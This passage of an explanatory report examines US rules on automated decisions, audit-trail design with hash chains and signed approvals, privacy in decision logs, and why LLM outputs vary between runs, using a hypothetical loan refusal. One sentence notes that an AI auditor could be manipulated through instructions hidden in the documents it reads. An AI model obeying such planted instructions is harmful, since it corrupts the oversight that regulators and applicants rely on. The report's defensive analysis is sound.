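The legislature had taken out the requirement to give reasons, and the August draft restored something close to it. The law firm Fisher Phillips explains in *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI assisted hiring and employment decisions* that a deployer would break the disclosure rule if it couldn't give the principal reasons why the tool produced an adverse result. The firm concludes that employers could not use a tool whose supplier can't provide reasons for an individual output. This would be a large change for employers and landlords but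 a smaller one for lenders, since Regulation B already makes them give reasons.

The draft also addresses officers who merely click "accept". *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, describes a presumption in the October version. The rules presume that an output materially influenced a decision if the output concerns the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it and the decision matches it. The deployer can rebut this by showing, for example, that the reviewer independently examined substantial information.

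Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, since a trained reviewer may reach the same answer as the software on independent grounds. He is right that agreement doesn't prove influence. Two assessors who work separately and are each correct 90 per cent of the time will agree on 82 per cent of yes-or-no cases. But only the deployer can know how its reviewer worked. Without the presumption, the attorney general would have to prove influence from records that the deployer had no reason to make. The presumption gives a lender a reason to record what its officer opened and why he agreed, because it would need those records to show that he made his own judgment.

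Crenshaw is less convincing on human review. The statute requires a trained reviewer who has authority to override the decision, considers primary evidence, and does not default to the output. Crenshaw writes that it requires only the training and authority, and that the draft goes too far beyond this. He leaves out the two requirements that matter most to the loan applicant.

Crenshaw's other objections are mostly practical. The October draft would make deployers name each source of personal data, down to the specific data broker, and would presume that they know what their suppliers used. It would also make them hand over a system's final score, classification or recommendation on request. He fears that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a fraud model operates, which is a fair concern for fraud models but a weak reason to withhold the words "gambling debt" from the person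 they describe.

Tech, banking and other business groups also asked for more time to comply when they spoke at the October hearing, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. EPIC, a privacy group, and two consumer organisations asked for stronger rules. Weiser's office has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw points out that this offer doesn't bind the office. Companies have a legitimate grievance if the final rules appear days before they apply.

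### The lawsuit that suspended enforcement

In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the 2024 Act, arguing that it would force developers to promote Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the company objected in particular to the Act's exclusion of efforts to increase diversity from its definition of discrimination. The US government joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. Levi and Ghaemmaghami call this the first federal intervention in a suit against a state AI law.

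Weiser agreed not to enforce the Act for the time being, and the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) made that agreement an order on 27 April. The order also covers any law that replaced the Act in the same legislative session, so it covers SB 26-189. It bars enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, a temporary block while the case continues.

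It isn't clear when xAI must make that request. The order gives it 28 days from the "final adoption of rulemaking implementing SB24-205 or any legislation" that replaces or amends it. Davis Wright Tremaine counted the 28 days from the new legislation, which would have made the deadline 11 June. The wording can also mean 28 days after the attorney general adopts the rules for the new law. Under the second reading, if he adopted them on 15 December, xAI would have until 12 January to file, and the court would then need time to decide. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was still suspended in October.

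SB 26-189 could therefore take effect on 1 January with nobody able to enforce it. A lender that failed to send notices in the first weeks might never face action over them, because the order shields companies from enforcement over violations during the pause, even after the pause ends. xAI may find the new law harder to challenge, since the legislature removed the discrimination duties at the centre of its complaint. It could still argue that the required disclosures are compelled speech, but Regulation B has required lenders to explain refusals for decades.

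### California's two sets of rules

California regulates automated decisions through its privacy law and, separately, its employment law. The privacy rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) apply from 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, finds that these rules cover fewer systems than Colorado's but require more of those systems.

They apply only to larger businesses, such as those with annual revenue above roughly $28 million, whereas Colorado has no minimum size. They also cover a tool only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A tool falls outside the rules if a human reviewer knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. An officer who only clicks "accept" wouldn't meet that test.

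A business covered by the rules must explain beforehand what the system does and how the person can opt out. It can refuse an opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. On request, it must also tell the person how the system processed their information and what output it produced. This disclosure goes beyond what Colorado's statute requires and would probably reveal the gambling label.

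The loan applicant would be unlikely to benefit from the rules. They list lending among the decisions they cover, but California's privacy law exempts personal information that is subject to the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which governs financial privacy. Bank statements that a consumer gives to a lender with a loan application normally fall under that Act.

California's employment rules have applied since October 2025. They cover software that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one, so an employer can't avoid them by having a recruiter approve the result. Suppose software ranks 200 applicants and a recruiter interviews the top ten. California's employment rules apply, and Colorado's law would also apply if the job were there. California's privacy rules would apply only if the recruiter's role was too superficial to count as human involvement.

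Employers must keep the data that such a system used or produced for four years. This is the most useful of the American retention rules for reconstructing a decision, because it extends to inputs and outputs about individual applicants. The periods vary widely from rule to rule:

| Rule | What the organisation must keep | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B (federal) | Consumer's application, refusal notice, information used to evaluate the applicant | 25 months after notice |
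| Colorado SB 26-189 | Records needed to show compliance | 3 years after the decision |
| California privacy rules | People's requests and the business's replies | 24 months |
| California privacy rules | Assessments of privacy risk | 5 years, or as long as the processing continues if that is longer |
| California employment rules | Automated-decision data and personnel records | 4 years |

California's SB 524 works differently again, since it ties the life of an AI-written police draft to that of the official report.

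### Hospitals and power plants

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates clinical tools according to their intended use and has no separate licence for LLMs. A tool meant to diagnose or treat disease is generally a medical device. Its maker must have evidence that it is safe and effective for that purpose, and often needs authorisation before selling it. Makers can agree with the FDA in advance on how they will update the software and test the updates, which matters for products built on models that change often.

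In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the tool must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from medical information such as patient records or guidelines, and must advise a health professional rather than a patient. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software. An LLM that suggests a drug might qualify if it displays the guideline and test results behind the suggestion, but would not if it displays no basis. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its reading of the exemption. It no longer intends to enforce device rules against a tool merely because the tool offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate.

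Colorado's law adds little here. It largely exempts hospitals and other organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, and it exempts medical devices that the FDA oversees. A Colorado hospital could use a decision-support tool that is exempt from FDA review and owe patients only a general notice that it uses advanced technologies. Patients would depend on the clinician's professional duties and on ordinary malpractice law.

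In December 2025, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from several countries published principles for using AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that control physical processes such as water treatment and power generation. The agencies advise that LLMs almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these settings, and that operators should keep humans responsible and build systems that fail safely when the AI is wrong. The principles are advisory and carry no penalty, but an operator that let an LLM decide when to open a pressure valve would have trouble explaining afterwards why it had ignored them.

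### Attempts to override the states

Federal law can displace, or pre-empt, state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Republican lawmakers tried again to pre-empt state AI laws that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). President Trump's executive order of December 2025 singled out Colorado's 2024 Act and created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

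In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that it would also write existing federal AI programmes into law. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

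In July the administration separately issued a proposal against state laws that it considered ideological. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, notes that the proposal named Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed. EPIC has opposed each of these moves since December 2025, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) summarised its position in late November. EPIC has a strong case on the executive order, because a president can direct lawyers to sue but can't repeal a state statute by order. An agency can sometimes displace state law, but only with authority from Congress.

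As of December 2026, Congress has not passed a general override of state AI laws, so the laws in Colorado and California stand, subject to the order in xAI's case. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue after the Democrats' gains in the November elections, but thinks a federal standard is possible.

Companies are right that differing state and local rules cost them money. The employer that ranks 200 applicants has to apply one definition in Colorado and two others in California. New York City requires a bias audit of some hiring tools, and Connecticut now requires employers to disclose whether AI played a part in mass layoffs. A large company can follow the strictest rule everywhere, but a business with 30 employees may not know which rules apply to it. Some of the differences don't protect anyone in particular, such as having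 to keep records for three years in one state and four in another.

This is an argument for one national rule, but most attempts so far have focused more on removing state rules than on replacing them. If a federal override covered state laws on automated decisions, the loan applicant would still receive specific reasons, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act is federal. A job applicant whom software ranked 150th out of 200 would usually have no equivalent right to reasons. Federal law bans discrimination in hiring, but it doesn't generally make employers explain rejections, and in April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects rather than intent.

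A three-year override could have effects that last after the states get their powers back. An employer with no duty to keep its rankings could delete them during the override, and a state that restored its rules in year four could not recover the deleted rankings.

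## What must an audit trail contain, and how is it built?

None of these laws lists everything an auditor would need to reconstruct the loan refusal. Ojewale and colleagues come closer with an audit trail design that links technical events to the people and approvals behind them. They imagine a bank whose mortgage chatbot recommends an unsuitable product. The bank may well have the facts it needs to investigate, such as which version was running and who approved it, but they are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

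### From training data to the loan office

Three companies contributed to the loan refusal, and under this design each would keep its own part of the trail. The LLM's provider would record where its training data came from, how it filtered the data, how it trained the model and which test results justified the release. The software firm would record which version of the LLM it chose, the licence terms, the intended uses and who was responsible. Ojewale and colleagues treat this choice as a governance decision because the product inherits the model's limitations.

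The firm then adapts the model to loans. Ojewale and colleagues ask firms to record changes to a model's instructions as carefully as they record retraining, so prompts, document indexes, tool definitions and safety rules all get version numbers, dates and authors. If someone added a sentence about unexplained transfers to the instructions, the firm would log it as a change to the product, along with that person's name. The firm also records what it tested, what limitations it knew of and who decided that the product was ready.

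When switching the product on, the lender records the version, the settings, which customers the product will serve and who can switch it off. From then on, the lender also records periodic checks, complaints, incidents and the reason for every update.

The lender usually can't see the software firm's records, so Ojewale and colleagues propose signed pointers. The firm publishes a digitally signed reference to an entry in its own log, along with a few harmless fields such as a version number. The lender's auditor could then confirm that version 14 of the prompt was in use on 14 March without reading the prompt. To learn whether it mentioned gambling, the auditor would still need the firm to produce the text.

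### Approvals, waivers and attestations

Ordinary logging software records what machines did. Ojewale and colleagues add three kinds of entry that people write. An approval authorises a dataset, a model version or a wider rollout. A risk waiver permits a departure from a normal control for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is a person's assurance that something is true, such as that the tests were complete. Each entry names the person responsible and gives the reasons, the versions and uses it covers, and references to supporting documents.

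The lender's head of credit risk might approve the loan product for loans under €10,000, on condition that an officer opens the bank statements before refusing anyone. She might later sign a waiver that lets the lender skip one monthly accuracy check. An auditor who found the missing check could tell that somebody had permitted it. The lender could also configure its software to block any version without an approval on file.

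An approval entry is weak evidence of approval if anyone can type it. In the humanities grants case, DOGE staff typed the acting chairperson's name on the termination notices. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) recommends that each approval carry a cryptographic signature that ties the approver to the specific action.

Requiring a written reason is a weaker safeguard. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, describe an LLM tool for safety analysis that won't export a report with unresolved errors unless the engineer enters a justification. The tool stores the justification word for word but checks only that the field isn't empty, so "OK" would pass, though the engineer might later have to defend it in court.

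### Capture, storage and use

The design has three layers. In the capture layer, small programs called emitters attach to a company's existing software and send an entry to the trail whenever something relevant happens, such as the end of a training run or a request to the LLM. People enter approvals and waivers through a form.

The storage layer keeps the entries in a file or database that allows additions but no edits. The third layer gives auditors tools to check that nobody has altered the entries, filter them by model or date, compare two versions of a product, and export a selection for a regulator. The system can also log each export, which creates a record of who inspected what.

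Every entry has the same core fields, including the time, the person or program responsible, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. No core field identifies an individual case, although a company can add that information under "details". The design is therefore better suited to finding out what changed in a given month than why a lender refused a particular applicant. Ojewale and colleagues concede that the bank in their hypothetical example would still have to analyse its logs and interview staff to learn why a customer received bad advice.

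*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) starts from the individual conclusion. Each entry in Nakrani's software links to the earlier entries it depended on, so a reviewer can trace the refusal back to the officer's sign-off, the LLM's memo and the bank statements. A lender would need both these links and the lifecycle trail, because the links lead to a version number and the trail records how that version came to be in use.

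Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source version of their design. They describe its overhead as modest but publish no measurements. They also acknowledge that a trail doesn't establish causes. It can show that the prompt changed on Monday and refusals rose on Tuesday, but not that the change caused the rise. A busy system can generate millions of entries, which people can't review without further software. Ojewale and colleagues leave it to future research to study how auditors and regulators would use such a trail, and whether keeping one changes anyone's behaviour.

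### A record of the refusal

The lender's record might look like this, with invented details. It expands the bare log entry shown earlier, which left out the gambling debt.

| Field | Entry | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Case and time | Request 5521, 14 March, 09:14 | Did the refusal come before or after a change to the product? |
| Model version | LLM 3.2 in loan product 5.1 | Which versions were in use that day? |
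| Prompt template | "Credit memo", version 14, full text on file | Did the software firm tell the LLM to treat large transfers as gambling? |
| Retrieved documents | Bank statements, 6 of 7 pages; lending policy, January edition | Did every page reach the model? |
| Settings | Temperature 0 (always pick the likeliest token); filters on | Which settings were in use? |
| Tool call | Calculator: income €2,900, monthly debts €1,150 | Did the supposed debt affect the result? |
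| Output | "€800 on 3 March: repayment of gambling debt. Recommend refusal." | Which transaction was it, and what did the lender take it to be? |
| Reviewer's action | Officer 17 opened the memo at 09:16:10 and accepted it at 09:16:31; did not open the statements | Did the officer check, and did he have time to? |
| Approval in force | Head of credit risk, 10 January; loans under €10,000; officer must open the statements; test report 41 | Who approved the product for this task, and had the lender tested it? |
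| Refusal letter | Full text, sent at 09:20 | Do the reasons in the letter match the memo? |
| Integrity data | Hash of the previous entry and of this one | Could anyone have altered the record since? |

An auditor would notice that one page of the statements never reached the LLM, and that the officer accepted the memo after 21 seconds without opening the statements. Not opening them clearly breached a condition in the approval, which the auditor can establish because this log has a field for opening the statements. The auditor would have to look into the missing page further, since it may have been blank.

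Even this record can't show a pattern across applicants, what a correct reading would have led to, or whether the reason given in the memo produced the recommendation.

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave an LLM's step-by-step reasoning out of their records. They argue that its form varies between models, that it raises privacy problems and that some providers may forbid customers to log it. Leaving it out is sensible if nobody at the lender sees it. But if the officer reads it before deciding, it is part of what he relied on and belongs in the file with the memo.

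The lender can't record all the facts in the table at once. In a log that allows no edits, the officer's decision has to be a new entry, because the software can't add it to the entry for the LLM's recommendation. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, likewise distinguish between a recommendation, a decision and its execution. The refusal would therefore produce at least three entries that share a request number.

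The lender should also keep failed and repeated attempts. *VCT* (2026) points out that a single line of entries doesn't capture how conversations with LLMs branch when users go back and try again. If the officer asked for a memo three times and the first two recommended approval, a log with only the third memo would be accurate but seriously misleading.

### How a hash chain exposes a change

A regulator who receives these entries months later needs to know whether anyone has edited them. The usual solution uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short code of fixed length. SHA-256, the function Ojewale and colleagues use, produces a 64-character code. The same text always gives the same code, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code.

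A hash chain includes each entry's hash in the calculation of the next:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} || e_i)

Here e_i is the text of entry i, h_i is its hash, H is the hash function, and || means joining two pieces of text end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so Ojewale and colleagues use the fixed word "GENESIS" as h_0.

For the loan refusal, the three entries might be:

- e_1: *09:14. LLM recommends refusal.*
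- e_2: *09:16. Officer 17 accepts. Statements not opened.*
- e_3: *09:20. Refusal letter sent.*

With invented hashes, shortened to four characters, the software calculates:

1. h_1 = H(GENESIS || e_1) = 7c1e
2. h_2 = H(7c1e || e_2) = a940
3. h_3 = H(a940 || e_3) = 3fd2

Suppose a manager changes "Statements not opened" to "Statements opened". An auditor who recalculates the second hash gets 51b8, which doesn't match the stored a940. The manager could replace a940 with 51b8, but the third hash depends on the second, so it would then be wrong. To hide the change, he would have to replace every later hash in the log as well.

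| What the manager changes | Stored h_1 | Stored h_2 | Stored h_3 | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7c1e | a940 | 3fd2 | Passes |
| The text of e_2 | 7c1e | a940 (should be 51b8) | 3fd2 | Fails at entry 2 |
| e_2 and h_2 | 7c1e | 51b8 | 3fd2 (should be c06d) | Fails at entry 3 |
| e_2, h_2 and h_3 | 7c1e | 51b8 | c06d | Passes, unless someone outside kept 3fd2 |

All this takes very little time and storage. In Nakrani's tests, recording an entry took 22.42 microseconds with the chain and 0.24 without it, and checking 100,000 entries took 1.21 seconds. He also edited, reordered, deleted or inserted entries in 2,000 trials, and the check detected the change every time. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes of storage per entry for their fuller system, compared with 272 bytes for a plain log.

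At those rates, a lender that made 10,000 entries a day would need half a second of computing and about 5 megabytes of storage daily. The stored documents would take up more space. Neither paper measured the staff time needed to connect the recorder to existing systems and fill in approvals properly, which is probably the main cost.

### What a valid chain can hide

A chain protects only the records someone adds to it. If the officer pasted the statements into a public chatbot on his phone, the lender's chain would have no record of it and would still pass every check. For this reason, Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals.

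A lender can reduce the gap by making the logged route the only one that works. In *Mandato*, Racioppi (2026) proposes a gateway much like McCann's gate on actions. An AI agent's tools accept requests only from the gateway, which logs them all. He has published the design but no test results. The software can also log an entry before each call to the LLM and another after it, as in the experiments reported in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026). A first entry with no second would show that a call failed or that its result went missing. An even simpler check is to compare the number of refusal letters sent with the number of refusals logged.

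The entries can also be false from the start. Nakrani's guarantee assumes honest recording, so if the software logged "statements opened" whenever an officer's screen displayed the file name, the chain would preserve the mistake. The model version is also only what the provider reports, but *IMMACULATE* (2026) offers a way to check it. The provider publishes a hash of its model in advance and stores about a kilobyte of intermediate results for each token. An auditor can then demand proof that the named model produced a given reply. Most lenders don't yet keep the prompt, so this check would be a later refinement.

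The third weakness, shown in the last row of the table, is that anyone who controls the whole log can edit an entry and recalculate every later hash in seconds. Deleting the most recent entries is even easier, because the remaining chain is still valid. Recalculating the chain reveals this truncation only if the auditor knows from another source how the log ended, although Ojewale and colleagues write that recalculation confirms that nobody has truncated the log. When Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a chain on its own, it exposed edits and deletions at nine of ten positions but missed them at the last entry. It exposed none of ten forks, in which the owner keeps two versions of the log and shows each to different people.

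Protecting logs from tampering is an old problem. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to protect entries made before an attacker takes over the logging machine, but not those made afterwards. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach) assumes that the log's keeper can't be trusted at all. In its design, auditors keep evidence of the log's earlier state and make the keeper prove that the present log is consistent with it.

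The lender has to give its latest hash to someone it doesn't control. If an outside auditor had received 3fd2 that evening, the auditor could tell that the log had been changed, because the manager's rewritten version ends in c06d. The lender could also use a timestamping service. Racioppi notes that EU law presumes data to be intact if they carry a "qualified" timestamp from an approved service, so anyone who disputed the log would have to show that it was wrong.

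Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their hashes on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. They first group the entries into batches of 100. The software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash represents the whole batch, a structure called a Merkle tree. To prove that the applicant's entry was in the batch, the lender needs to disclose only that entry and seven hashes, which keeps other customers' data private. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing the hashes for 100,000 entries would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum network and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it.

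A blockchain is most useful to parties who can't agree on anyone to hold the hashes. A lender and its regulator can probably agree on an auditor or a timestamping service, and Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that using one may be cheaper and simpler. Whichever they choose, someone can still alter entries undetected before the next hash is sent. If the lender sends one each night, its staff have up to a working day to alter an entry.

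### Finding the evidence

An intact log is of little use if the auditor can't find anything in it. In *Reliable Before Profitable*, Mao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested how much a log's organisation matters. Their QuantHarness system uses an LLM to turn a written request into a stock-trading strategy, tests the strategy on past prices and stores the files from every stage.

Mao and colleagues took 44 run records from 30 tasks. In 28 of the records, they had tampered with the strategy's code after its approval, and a safeguard had blocked the altered code in half of those. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then acted as the auditor. For each record, it had to find 12 or 13 items, such as the approved code and the test report, and return the exact location and hash of each. The researchers also checked whether the evidence it found was enough for a replay, which means rerunning a logged decision from its recorded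 inputs and settings to see whether the result is the same.

When the files were arranged by stage, with descriptive names and links between them, the auditor found 100 per cent of the items and all 44 replays succeeded. When the same files had numbers instead of descriptive names and no links, it found 43.2 per cent and no replay succeeded. With only the final files, it found 27.6 per cent and again no replay succeeded.

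The test probably exaggerates the benefit of organised files. The auditor could make only 12 look-ups per record. In the organised version, one look-up could return several items, while in the others the auditor had to search and read through the files. A human auditor given a week would surely find more than 43 per cent. Replay also failed if even one input was missing.

The setting was also easier to replay than a loan decision would be, because Mao and colleagues reran ordinary programs on a fixed set of market prices. They reused the saved verdict of the LLM that had reviewed the strategy instead of asking it to judge again. Their result supports keeping intermediate files and indexing them well, but it doesn't show that an LLM would write the same memo twice.

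Bindschaedler and colleagues found a similar effect in a simpler test, in which they searched an artificial log for a particular safety check. A text search returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of a dedicated field returned just the correct one. The lender's cheapest improvement may be to put the request number on every file connected with an application.

### Logging against privacy

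A log of full prompts serves the applicant best, but it is also the most intrusive record. It would copy her bank statements, which may show payments to a clinic, a trade union or a divorce lawyer. In a hospital, the prompt may contain most of a patient's medical record.

*Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) warns that organisations tend to log everything in case they later need to prove compliance. In 2022, Belgian regulators reprimanded an organisation for logging too much information about people's erasure requests. The paper advises organisations to log only what is essential, keep erased data out of logs and set an expiry date.

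Erasing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, so the usual remedy is to store the text elsewhere and put only its hash in the chain. The lender can then delete the text without affecting the chain. It can also encrypt the text and later destroy the key. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) points out, for the stored memories of AI agents, that destroying the key makes the data unreadable even in back-ups that the operator can't rewrite.

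Bindschaedler and colleagues use this method, but they note that their software derives each entry's key from a key for the whole batch, so destroying one entry's key does not erase the entry while the batch key survives. They leave open whether this kind of erasure satisfies the GDPR. The GDPR lets an organisation refuse erasure if another law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim, so a lender needn't destroy evidence during a dispute.

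The lender has three main options:

| What the lender keeps | What an auditor can prove | What the auditor can't prove | Main privacy risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text in the ordinary log | What the LLM read, and that it called the transfer a gambling debt | Whether the text is true | Many employees, or one thief, can read thousands of statements |
| Hashes only | That a text produced later is exactly the one the LLM read or wrote | What the text was, if no exact copy survives | People can link or guess some hashed data |
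| Encrypted full text, with hashes in the chain | The same as with full text, for each case the lender unlocks | Patterns across cases that stay locked | Whoever holds the master key can read everything |

Keeping only hashes is a common default. Tetteh and colleagues' tool does so unless the user asks for full text, and the software by Ojewale and colleagues logs hashes of each request and reply, with an optional short preview. This works if someone else has the original. The applicant has her own bank statements, but their hash would match only if someone converted them into text exactly as the lender's software did, including the spacing. Only the lender has the memo, so if the lender deletes it, the hash can prove that a memo existed but not whether it mentioned gambling.

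Hashes can also compromise privacy. *Fixed-Key Typed Audit Programs for Reinterpretation-Resistant, Post-Seal Claim-Local Auditing* (2026) cautions that they can link records, since the same document always gives the same hash. Someone can also guess a short entry by hashing every likely answer and looking for a match. Adding a secret random value to the text before hashing prevents both.

With restricted access, the lender keeps everything but unlocks only what an investigation needs. In the system by Bindschaedler and colleagues, an auditor investigating three entries out of a thousand receives three keys, decrypts those entries, and checks them against the hashes in the chain. The protection depends on cooperation, because a court can open every entry in a batch by ordering the lender to hand over the batch key.

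*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes a stricter system in which only a software auditor inside secure hardware can read the data. The system limits the number of questions and the possible answers, so 20 yes-or-no answers can reveal at most 20 bits of information. A regulator could use it to count the memos that mention gambling without reading any customer's statements. It would work poorly for the applicant's own case, because she and the judge need to see the actual words. Someone could also manipulate the software auditor by hiding instructions in the documents.

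For decisions such as loan refusals, it is better to keep the full text, encrypted and with its hash in the audit trail's hash chain, until at least the deadline for a legal claim. Ojewale and colleagues advise organisations to prefer metadata to raw text, which is good advice for a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours. A lender that followed it for these decisions would keep the version numbers, times and approvals but lose the sentence the applicant needs to dispute.

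The loan officer has a privacy interest too. A log that shows he accepted a memo in 21 seconds could help the applicant, but his employer could use the same field to rank officers by speed. Ojewale and colleagues warn that audit logs shouldn't become an excuse for surveillance of workers. Surveillance could also make the log less reliable as evidence, because an officer who knows the lender times him may open the statements, wait a minute and click "accept" without reading them.

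## Can a logged decision be reproduced?

The lender has a record of the LLM's input, its version and what it wrote about the gambling debt. An auditor might want to rerun the request to see whether it produces the same memo. Often it won't, because an LLM can answer the same prompt differently even with random sampling turned off. Engineers can prevent this on hardware they control, but researchers disagree about whether regulated businesses need to.

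### Why the same prompt gives different answers

Some of the variation is deliberate. The software normally picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose that after "repayment of a" the LLM gives "gambling" 60 per cent and "personal" 40 per cent. At a temperature of 0.5 the split becomes 69 to 31, and at 0 the software always picks "gambling".

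The lender's record shows temperature 0, so the memo ought to come out the same every time. Computer arithmetic gets in the way. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change the total. With three significant digits:

(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000 + 4 = 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,000 + 8 = 1,010

In the first line, rounding removes each 4 as it is added. In the second, the two 4s together are large enough to change the rounded total. An LLM performs an enormous number of additions for every token, on graphics processors (GPUs) that split long sums into pieces.

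Researchers have offered two explanations for why the order of additions changes between runs on the same machine. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, point to parallel threads that finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) calls that explanation incomplete, because a GPU that multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times gave exactly the same result each time. It attributes the changes to batching instead. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the number of requests affects how the software splits up the sums. The applicant's file could therefore produce slightly different numbers when the server is busy than when it is quiet. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also identifies varying batch sizes as the largest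 source of differences between runs.

These differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91, while another gave "have" 46.65 and "know" 46.64. After such a flip, the LLM continues from a different text, and the two answers can differ widely. Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Unlike that harmless flip, one between "gambling" and "personal" would do harm.

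Oswald, Pérignon and colleagues add two more causes: silent model updates and expert routing, in which a model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Faults in the serving software can also change answers. In September 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a wrongly compiled sampling program had caused random anomalies in Claude's replies at certain batch sizes.

### Small models or careful serving?

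Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, concluded that banks should choose small models. They gave five models three financial tasks and ran each task 16 times at each of two temperatures, 480 runs in all. At temperature 0, this percentage of the outputs was identical:

| Model and size in billions of parameters (roughly, its weights) | Questions about banks' annual reports | Database queries | Client summaries |
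|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Granite 3, 8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral Medium, size not stated | 56 | 100 | 88 |
| GPT-OSS, 120 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

The paper classed the two smallest models as fit for all regulated tasks and the largest as "non-compliant". But it tested only five models, too few to separate the effect of size from their other differences. Sixteen identical outputs are also compatible with a true consistency rate of about 81 per cent, according to the paper's confidence intervals.

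Experiments suggest that the serving set-up can change a model's answers even when the model stays the same. Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at temperature 0 on twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. In the usual 16-bit format, one model's answers diverged on over 90 per cent of the questions in a mathematics test. In a more precise 32-bit format, which doubles memory use and running time, they diverged on 2.2 per cent. Accuracy also varied between set-ups for Qwen2.5 7B, which had scored 100 per cent in *LLM Output Drift*.

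Large models can also be perfectly repeatable. The Qwen model that produced 80 different texts about Feynman has 235 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as GPT-OSS-120B. After Thinking Machines Lab replaced the parts of the software whose sums depended on batch size, the model produced 1,000 identical texts. In a speed test on a smaller model, the change raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

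In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) classified sentences from British party manifestos 100 times each through OpenRouter, a service that passes each query to one of many hosting companies. Depending on the model, 26 to 92 per cent of sentences got the same label every time. For five of the eight models, most of the variation arose within a single host. On the researchers' own hardware, the same task was perfectly repeatable at temperature 0.

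*Same Prompt, Different Answer* (Rover, Siqueira and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap across 4,104 runs. Models reached over the internet repeated their own output 22.1 per cent of the time, while locally run models did so 95.6 per cent of the time. On its own, this comparison might partly reflect model size, since people tend to run smaller models locally.

Model size may still affect consistency indirectly, because large models usually need more GPUs, and Yuan and colleagues found that token probabilities tended to vary more on four GPUs than on two. Khatchadourian and Franco themselves attribute the inconsistency of 120-billion-parameter models to "batch effects", which depend on the server. A lender that buys a small model for its consistency could therefore lose it when the supplier changes hosts.

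### A log that recorded choices nobody made

A replay is only as informative as the record it is compared with. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analyses 2,957 runs in which LLM agents handled invented cases of suspicious transactions and faulty data. The current version of the paper discloses several defects in its own logs:

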